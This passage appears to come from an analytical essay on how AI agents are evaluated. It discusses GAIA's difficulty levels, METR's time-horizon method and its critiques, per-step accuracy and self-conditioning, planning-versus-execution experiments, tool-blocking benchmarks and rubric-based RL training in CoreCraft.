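The instructions also affect agents' results. Barres and colleagues tried a second policy document that gave more detailed steps for each kind of problem. It helped agents slightly on ordinary tasks, but it hurt both models when they already had the list of correct steps. More generally, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-Calling and RL Training* (2026) finds that tool-calling results can be highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices that evaluators often don't document, including the random seed, the system prompt and how the harness carries earlier reasoning forward.

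A model's settings can make an even bigger difference. On DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2's average case accuracy was 44.6% at high reasoning effort and 4.5% with reasoning switched off. It makes little sense to assign the model a planning level without stating its reasoning effort.

### What tests of single abilities miss

The main argument for whole tasks is that they measure whether an agent can do what users want. A customer wants working mobile data and doesn't care how the agent would score on a test of function parameters. A whole task can also reveal an ability that nobody thought to list. Anyone testing Surge AI's five levels separately could easily have missed the drop of 18 to 25 points that appeared when a customer had to carry out some of the steps.

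An agent may also have each ability a task requires but fail to combine them. For example, an agent that plans well and makes correct tool calls when tested on each separately might lose track of its plan once tool results fill its memory. Zhang and colleagues report a similar problem in DeepPlanning, where models met most individual requirements but seldom produced a fully correct plan. They conclude that agents struggle to combine correct actions into a coherent whole.

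The gap between the scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In travel planning, GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of the eight feasibility dimensions and met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of plans. If it passed each dimension 88.5% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all eight in about 38% of plans, and would also meet the personal requirements in about 31%. It actually did both in 35.0% of plans. For Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, the same calculation gives 11%, and the actual figure was 22.7%.

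Small chances of failure on nine separate requirements are therefore enough to explain the low share of perfect plans, without a special failure of integration. But some of those requirements, such as a timetable with no overlaps, do measure whether the parts fit together, and the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues read contained many problems of that kind. A direct test of integration would measure each ability alone, use those results to predict performance on whole tasks, and check whether agents fall short of the prediction.

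Success at one kind of whole task may not carry over to another. In the *Atria Dawn* comparison, the model of that name came first of seven on AutomationBench, with 53.8 to Claude Opus 5's 49.4. On JobBench, a test of professional work, Opus 5 came first with 68.0 and Atria Dawn came sixth with 50.3. A company choosing between them would learn more from a test that resembled its own work than from a general ranking.

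## Ranking tasks by length and difficulty

Evaluators can also rank tasks instead of abilities and report how far up the ranking an agent gets. They then don't have to decide whether a failed run shows poor planning or poor common sense, but they need a rule for which tasks are harder. The two best-known rankings use the number of steps a task takes and the time a skilled person needs to do it.

### GAIA's three levels

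*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) sorts 466 questions mainly by the number of steps needed to answer them. The questions are simple for people to understand but often tedious to answer, and each has one short correct answer. Annotators from Surge AI, which later proposed the five-level hierarchy, helped write the questions.

Level 1 questions need at most one tool and five steps. One asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. In one, the agent is given a photo of a pint of ice cream and asked how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard listed on Wikipedia. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. In one, the agent has to identify the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a NASA picture, find the group that astronaut trained with,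 and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space.

Mialon and colleagues call these definitions loose. The annotator who answered the acne question listed eight steps, three more than level 1 normally allows. The number of steps needed also depends on which facts a system has memorized. GPT-4 answered some questions without web access, mostly using memorized facts that the annotators had looked up.

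In 2023, GPT-4 with tools that a person picked for each question scored 30.3% at level 1, 9.7% at level 2 and zero at level 3. People scored 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3%, and took an average of about 7, 11 and 18 minutes per question. No system did better at a higher level than at a lower one, so the levels are ordered by difficulty. Longer questions give more chances to make a mistake, so this order isn't evidence that the lower levels are prerequisites for the higher ones.

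By October 2025, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. Today's best agents probably score much higher. Level 3 scores can be very noisy. *ReThinker* (2026) uses the 103 public questions that need only text, and only 12 of those are at level 3, so one more correct answer raises that score by about eight points.

Mialon and colleagues suggested that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably count as Competent AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale. That seems too generous, since the answers to GAIA's questions are facts that an agent can look up or calculate, and most skilled jobs involve much more.

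### How METR calculates a time horizon

A ranking with three levels can't distinguish between systems that all reach the top level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses a continuous scale called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which may be much shorter.

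Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. One that takes a person three seconds is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster.

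Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Next, they ran each model about eight times on each task and scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, they fitted a curve to the results:

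$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $s$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Item response theory uses a similar curve but estimates each task's difficulty from the test results instead of from how long the task takes humans.

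*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, succeeds on 50% of tasks about 55 minutes long and 80% of tasks about 20 minutes long. These two points determine the curve. The difference between the base-2 logarithms of 55 and 20 is 1.46, and a success rate of 80% requires $s$ × 1.46 to equal 1.39, so $s$ is about 0.95. The formula then predicts the success rate for a task of any length.

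| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 26% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

If the curve were flatter, with $s$ at 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be 55 minutes but the 80% horizon would fall to 11 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task someone could reasonably give them without checking the result. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

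In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with these systems is reliability. This is a fair criticism of how people use the graph, but it matters less for the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. They also say they had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates like 95%, which is closer to what a shop would want before letting an agent issue refunds alone.

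Kwa and colleagues note that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. Even the 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that a model has an 80% chance of completing any particular task.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The first horizon estimates ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software in January and got the same long-run doubling time, although it kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

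Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, which would have taken nearly two years at the earlier rate.

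Long horizons are hard to estimate precisely. If a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on the few longest tasks, or lies beyond them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The human times are also less certain for long tasks, because often fewer than half of people's attempts at them succeeded. METR has responded mainly by writing longer tasks, which helps until models pass those too.

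A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

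How people spend their time on short tasks may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of a 5- to 15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model could therefore pass through this range quickly without becoming much more capable. But the best models are now well above this range, so this overhead can't explain the current pace.

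### Whose hours count

The same task can take one person much longer than another. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the gap between the two groups' times held for all tasks, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would shrink to between 6 and 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. A time horizon therefore better reflects how long a task takes a capable newcomer than how long it takes someone who knows the project well. The comparison used only a handful of problems, so the exact range isn't very reliable.

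The choice to count only successful human attempts also matters. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human participants in the same way as for the models, it was about 1.5 hours, shorter than o3's, even though participants could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better.

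Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the group of people METR timed exceedingly small and biased. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

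This supports METR's position that the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. A constant error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

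### Tidy tasks and real work

In METR's original tasks, code scores the result, the environment changes only when the agent acts, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. No other agents are involved, and resources such as money or computing time are rarely limited. Most real jobs differ in at least one of these ways.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, performance improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence against the claim that models are improving only on tidy tasks, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

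Work that passes an automatic test may still be unacceptable. METR's *Notes* includes a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

The November 2026 update added tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to all of them.

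OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

If the typical task is near the middle of each range, applying METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is fast, but the October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work, and that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than in forecasts based on the chart. The same rough calculation supports his claim about growth, since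 it gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. However, two success rates for tasks longer than two hours are a weak basis for estimating horizons that short.

Both measurements could be right despite the gap. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they resemble the maintainers' times in METR's study, and we would expect a gap of 5 to 18 times from that alone. Messier work and stricter standards probably contribute to it too. A company that wants to know how long a task it can delegate should measure this on its own work, with times from its own staff.

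Length is also a poor guide to differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of this variation may be because monitoring tasks are shorter. But the time a task takes people can't be the whole explanation, because *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people find simple and quickly does other things that would take people an extremely long time.

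### A level above planning, or a separate scale

A task can be long without needing much planning. Copying 3,000 delivery addresses by hand from one database to another could take a person a week, but it mostly requires correct tool calls and keeping one's place. This is a reason not to add long-horizon execution to a capability hierarchy as a level above planning. The two may still be linked, as Burnell and colleagues expect, since an agent that can't plan for ten minutes is unlikely to manage a two-week project.

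A short task can also need an ability from the top of the hierarchy. In CoreCraft, GPT-5 missed that one refund request required a return, though a person could work this out in a minute.

It therefore seems better to treat long-horizon execution as a separate scale, along which evaluators can test every level. The invented tasks below apply this approach to Surge AI's five levels.

| Level | A few minutes | A day or more |
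|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Look up one order | Move thousands of records between databases |
| Planning | List everyone who bought a recalled part | Organise a stocktake across ten warehouses |
| Adaptability | Reword a search that found nothing | Rework a project after a supplier drops out |
| Groundedness | Quote one price correctly | Keep every figure consistent in an annual report |
| Common sense | See that a refund requires a return | Notice that a client's accounts can't be right |

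An agent could do well in the left column and badly in the right, or do well on tool use in both columns and on common sense in neither. A single time horizon averages over all ten cells, weighted by whatever mix of tasks the evaluator chose.

The best argument for a separate level is that long tasks may require something that short ones don't, such as keeping track of a plan across thousands of steps. As with DeepPlanning, a researcher would have to show that agents fail whole tasks more often than their results on the parts predict. METR's finding that agents succeed less often on longer tasks doesn't show this, because small errors adding up step by step could also cause the decline.

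A time horizon also can't explain why a model fails. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's.

The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it passed more of the easy ones. Still, giving up and repeating a failed action are both arguably failures of adaptability, and they need opposite corrections. Training o1 to stop sooner when an approach wasn't working could easily shorten its time horizon.

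## Experiments that isolate or train one ability

To find out which ability causes an agent to fail, researchers can change a task so that it no longer requires a particular ability. For example, if an agent still fails when given a plan written by someone else, poor planning can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can also break a tool partway through a task to test how well the agent recovers, or train an agent on one kind of task and see what else improves.

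### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a long task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. Because the model is given each step and every fact it needs, the researchers treat mistakes as failures of execution, meaning failures to carry out a plan.

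The first tests used small and medium-sized Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over many turns. They slowly got worse when they received each number directly and only had to keep a running total, though they still did much better than on the full task. Most of the difficulty therefore came from updating the total while also looking up numbers.

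This is close to the test of integration that DeepPlanning lacked, because the models did much worse on the full task than their scores on the parts predict. It doesn't quite prove that combining abilities is a separate ability. The full task also requires a third skill, keeping track of a changing total, which isn't needed to look up a number or add two numbers.

### How step accuracy limits the length of a task

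Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. As with pass^k, its chance of completing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

$$p^H = s \qquad\text{so}\qquad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
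|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the horizon about ten times longer, but it would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps. The paper's title refers to this illusion.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, this time letting it reason first. GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Under the formula, these results correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%. Noise in an ordinary benchmark could easily hide a gap that small, yet GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long. Both models date from 2025, so current ones can probably go further.

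The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Real agents often correct mistakes, so the formula can underestimate the length of task they can complete. It also implies that a model's 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. METR found a ratio of four to six, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

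Even as an approximation, the formula shows why failure on a long task is weak evidence of poor planning. If an agent planned perfectly but got one tool call in a hundred wrong and couldn't recover from its errors, it would fail about half of all tasks that required 69 calls.

### When one mistake leads to another

The models' accuracy on each turn fell as they kept the running total over more turns, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. Either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes lowered their accuracy.

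To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with made-up ones, chose what share of those would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the right number to the previous total, so carrying forward a wrong total didn't count as a new mistake.

When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone causes some of the decline. But all the models, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because language models are trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and a series of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

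Mistakes also cluster in real agent runs, but that could be because some runs are harder than others. In this experiment, the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so the difficulty of the run can't explain the result.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers, and the setup had removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation history. Deleting older turns also helped models that didn't reason. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Some of this weakness therefore depends on what the harness keeps in the model's context.

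It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These figures depend on how they interpreted the notes, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment. Most agents now reason before they act, which should reduce the problem.

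### Giving web agents an expert's plan

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning from execution on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest GameStop. A model wrote a plan either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what must be true before and after each step. For comparison, the researchers prepared a third plan from the essential steps that experts had marked for each task. The same model then tried to carry out each plan.

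With the experts' plans, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano completed every step of 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. GPT-5 nano did only slightly worse with PDDL plans than with the experts' plans, so better planning alone would not have helped it much.

In one run, an agent had to find deals for Great Escape, an amusement park in the Six Flags chain. It made a sensible plan to open the deals section, select the park and collect the deals. But the website's menu didn't accept its choice of park. The agent reopened the menu and made the same selection twice more, and the run ended on the homepage without any deals.

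GPT-5 nano had other problems besides this repetition. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to visit directly didn't exist. When it had to describe each action in full, 34% of its actions were invalid, for example because they referred to a button that wasn't there. Letting it pick from a numbered list of available actions cut this to 2%, but it then often picked arbitrarily when it was unsure. The rate of invalid actions alone would therefore overstate how much its tool use had improved.

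Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. That seems right for these models, but "execution" here includes reading the page, choosing what to click and noticing whether the click worked. One agent had to filter a list by the Safety department and instead clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. The click worked, so the failure was arguably one of common sense, which is at the opposite end of Surge AI's hierarchy from tool use.

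Treating the experts' plans as perfect is also a problem. When the agents could explore a site and then write one new plan, they completed more tasks, although their plans matched the experts' less closely. A plan that suits a person may be hard for an agent to follow, so some failures with an expert's plan could still be planning failures.

The success rates are also approximate. GPT-5 nano judged whether each attempt succeeded, and the researchers agreed with it in 43 of the 50 cases they checked. All three agents used small, inexpensive models, and the bottleneck may be different for the best models.

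### Grading plans without running them

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, grading plans before anyone ran them. They tested 12 models on 4,209 cases from 22 subject areas. In some cases the model writes a complete plan, with every tool call, before it sees any results. In others it receives the record of a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model compares each answer with a reference solution, but can accept a different plan that would also work.

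The researchers also broke a tool that the agent needed and supplied a working substitute, or removed a needed tool so that the correct response was to refuse the task. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Switched to the substitute | Refused when a needed tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 65% |
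| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 77.7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 42.3% | 30% |

All 12 models did worse at writing whole plans than at choosing the next actions, and the gap was largest for the weaker models. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested both abilities on the same 300 underlying tasks, so differences between the tasks don't fully explain it. Planning ahead without feedback was the main limitation for most of these models.

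Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a correct whole plan less than a third as often as GPT-5, yet it recovered from a broken tool just as often. This shows that a model can replace a broken tool without being good at long plans, even though Surge AI ranks adaptability above planning. But the two tests differ greatly in difficulty. Recovering took one action, with a suitable substitute already on the list, while a whole plan could fail at any of many steps. A model might still need to plan well to recover from a more complicated problem.

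These results also suggest that adaptability is more than one ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched tools when one failed, but when no suitable tool existed, it refused the task only 16% of the time. Models can apparently respond well to an error message without being able to recognise that a task is impossible. GPT-5's refusals also varied with the kind of impossible task. It refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information.

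Adding irrelevant tools also lowered planning scores. With two to ten extra tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans dropped from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on next actions dropped only from 85.3% to 78.7%. The tasks hadn't changed, so a low planning score can partly reflect trouble choosing tools.

### Whether better plans lead to better results

A plan can score well with a grader and still fail in practice. To check for this, Sun and colleagues had three models write plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan, and the model that wrote it then revised it. The researchers ran the original and revised plans with the same harness and settings.

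When GPT-4o's plans were revised on τ²-bench, the share graded correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, and the model's average reward for completing tasks rose from 0.56 to 0.63. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct plans rose from 43.0% to 83.5% and the reward from 0.62 to 0.69. The two runs differed only in whether the plan was revised, so this is good evidence that better planning improves results.

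However, results improved much less than plans did. Execution may have held the agents back, or they may already have been correcting poor plans as they went. GPT-4o scored 0.54 without writing any plan beforehand, which makes the second explanation plausible. The grader may also have been too generous to plans that had been rewritten to answer this kind of criticism. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a large gain on a planning test can bring a customer only a modest benefit.

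### Blocking a tool that the agent needs

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests recovery over longer tasks. Each of its 327 retail tasks needs at least five tool calls. The 1,665 tools are too many to show an agent at once, so the agent has to search for them by describing the information it has or needs.

The researchers then blocked some of the useful tools by replacing them. If an agent needed the status of a refund, for example, the replacement might return an error message, return a nonsensical value such as "tuna" without any warning, or look up the status of the order instead. The agent could always get the answer in at least one other way.

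Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of questions correctly, the most of the ten models, and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% correctly. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

Tools that failed silently did the most harm. After receiving a wrong value from such a tool, GPT-5.4 used it in a later call 55.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 75.5% of the time. The models never used an error message this way. An evaluator might credit recovery to an agent's adaptability, but it seems to depend largely on a clear signal from the environment, as it does when software agents recover after a failed test.

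Even without blocking, in 72.4% of its failed runs GPT-5.4 obtained some useful information, made a call that didn't help, and then made no further progress. In 78% of the unhelpful calls that Liu and colleagues examined in failed runs, the agent had already discovered a tool that would have helped. Agents therefore had more trouble choosing well among known tools and recovering after an unhelpful call than finding tools.

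Most models improved by less than five percentage points when the researchers told them to keep exploring whenever they stopped with a wrong answer, up to five times. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its failures without blocking, though its instructions said that every task had a solution, while Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until it ran out of turns. As with GPT-4 and o1 in METR's study, these failures need opposite corrections.

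The fall from 30% to 11.4% probably overstates the agent's difficulty with recovery, because a longer route also requires more correct calls. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally declines on longer tasks even without blocking. A useful control would remove the blocked tools entirely, leaving the same long route but no misleading replacements. Any further drop with the replacements present would measure how much they mislead the agent.

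The results also suggest that valid tool calls may well have been a prerequisite for success, since no model that frequently made invalid calls did well. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, made invalid calls 51.7% of the time and answered only 3.1% of questions correctly. But every task requires at least five successful calls, so the design of the test could by itself explain why these models did badly. Valid calls were clearly not enough, because Qwen3-14B made invalid calls just 3.9% of the time and answered only 0.9% of questions correctly.

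### Training an agent in CoreCraft

Researchers can also test the hierarchy by training some abilities and checking whether others improve too. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, a model with downloadable weights, on 1,000 tasks from its simulated computer-parts shop. The model went through the tasks once, making 16 attempts at each, and each attempt ran in its own copy of the shop.

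After each attempt, a language model checked the final response against the task's rubric. The reward was the share of criteria the response met. A response that met seven of ten criteria received a reward of 0.7, even though it would have failed the benchmark. This lets a model learn from attempts that are only partly right.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same task. If the average is 0.5, training makes the choices in the 0.7 attempt more likely and those in a 0.3 attempt less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, none is above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

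After training, GLM 4.6 passed more of the 150 CoreCraft tasks that the researchers had held back. It also improved on three benchmarks outside CoreCraft.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, shop customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks | 18.8% | 25.6% |

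Toolathlon provides the best evidence that the model learned something general, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The model also became more consistent, passing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It took an average of 33.2 turns, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough work.

Still, this was one training run on one model, without a comparison group, so another copy of GLM 4.6 might have gained just as much from 1,000 tasks in a cruder simulation. The researchers attribute the gains to CoreCraft's realism, varied tasks and expert rubrics, but leave testing this to future work.

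### Why the training didn't test the order

The CoreCraft result fits a hierarchy in which training builds basic skills and then higher ones, but it fits an unordered list of abilities equally well. The tasks ranged from single lookups to long workflows, and the researchers split them randomly between training and testing, so the model practised easy and hard tasks together. Its scores rose on both simple function calls and long tasks, but this doesn't show whether the first improvement caused the second.

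Before training, GLM 4.6 also made more than 90% of simple function calls correctly. If tool use is a prerequisite for planning, the model had probably already met it. A fair test of whether practice on long workflows helps would need a model that starts out bad at tool calls.

Mehta and colleagues compared runs from before and after training. They noticed that the trained model put steps in a better order, applied dates and other conditions more accurately, and wrote clearer messages to customers. The first two changes resemble better planning and groundedness, but the researchers didn't count failures at each level. They suggest follow-up experiments that would simplify the rubrics or the simulated company, but these wouldn't separate one ability from another.

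Another paper from Surge AI comes closer to the idea of training a chosen level. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that rubric criteria can target all five levels, from correct tool calls to sensible inferences. They also give a more flexible reward:

$$r = R + \alpha B - \beta V$$

Here $R$ is the share of required criteria that a response meets, $B$ is the share of optional bonus criteria it meets, and $V$ is the share of prohibitions it violates. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set how much bonuses and violations matter.

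A shop could use this to discourage its refund agent from inventing facts. If the rubric has four prohibitions, including one against stating a delivery date that isn't in the records, and $\beta$ is 0.4, then the agent loses 0.1 for inventing a date. Raising $\beta$ to 0.8 would double the penalty. This should improve groundedness, but it might also lead the agent to omit dates that are in the records, unless another criterion requires them.

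In the paper, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow many instructions at once, using about 900 single requests with 10 to 40 criteria each. The share of criteria it met on new requests rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, although none of this training involved a conversation. This skill is narrower than a level of the hierarchy, and the paper doesn't test how rewarding one level affects the others.

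Mehta, Panavas and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over several. If so, developers could use short tasks to train a model on part of what makes long tasks difficult. But the experiment used no tools and only one training run, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Whether simple skills have to come first

Two studies of artificial reasoning problems come closer to testing the order of training, because the researchers controlled which skills each model practised. Neither involved agents using tools.

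*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares training on two component skills, reasoning from memorised facts and reasoning from facts in the prompt, with training directly on problems that combine them. Models that had already learned both skills needed less initial training before reinforcement learning could teach them to solve combined problems in new situations. They could also learn to combine the skills from less than a tenth of the combined data available.

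Saving data is a good reason to teach simple skills first, particularly if complicated training tasks are expensive to write. But if simple skills were strict prerequisites, practice on combined problems alone should achieve nothing, which would be a stronger result than saving data.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its models practised only chains of three operations, where each operation's result was the input to the next, yet they became good at single operations, which they had never practised alone. Reinforcement learning on the chains improved performance on single operations by 43.7% over supervised training alone.

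The researchers then took a model that had already learned from chains of three and gave it further reinforcement learning on either single operations or more chains. Practising single operations raised its accuracy on unfamiliar chains of four by 10 points, to 14.8%. Practising chains raised it much more. The researchers attribute the difference to learning how to pass a result from one operation to the next, which single operations can't teach.

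These findings are compatible. Learning the parts first can reduce the number of complicated examples a model needs, while practice on whole problems teaches both the parts and how to connect them. For example, a model might need correct tool calls to carry out a plan, yet learn to make those calls by attempting whole tasks. So even if abilities depend on one another in a fixed order, developers don't necessarily have to train them in that order.

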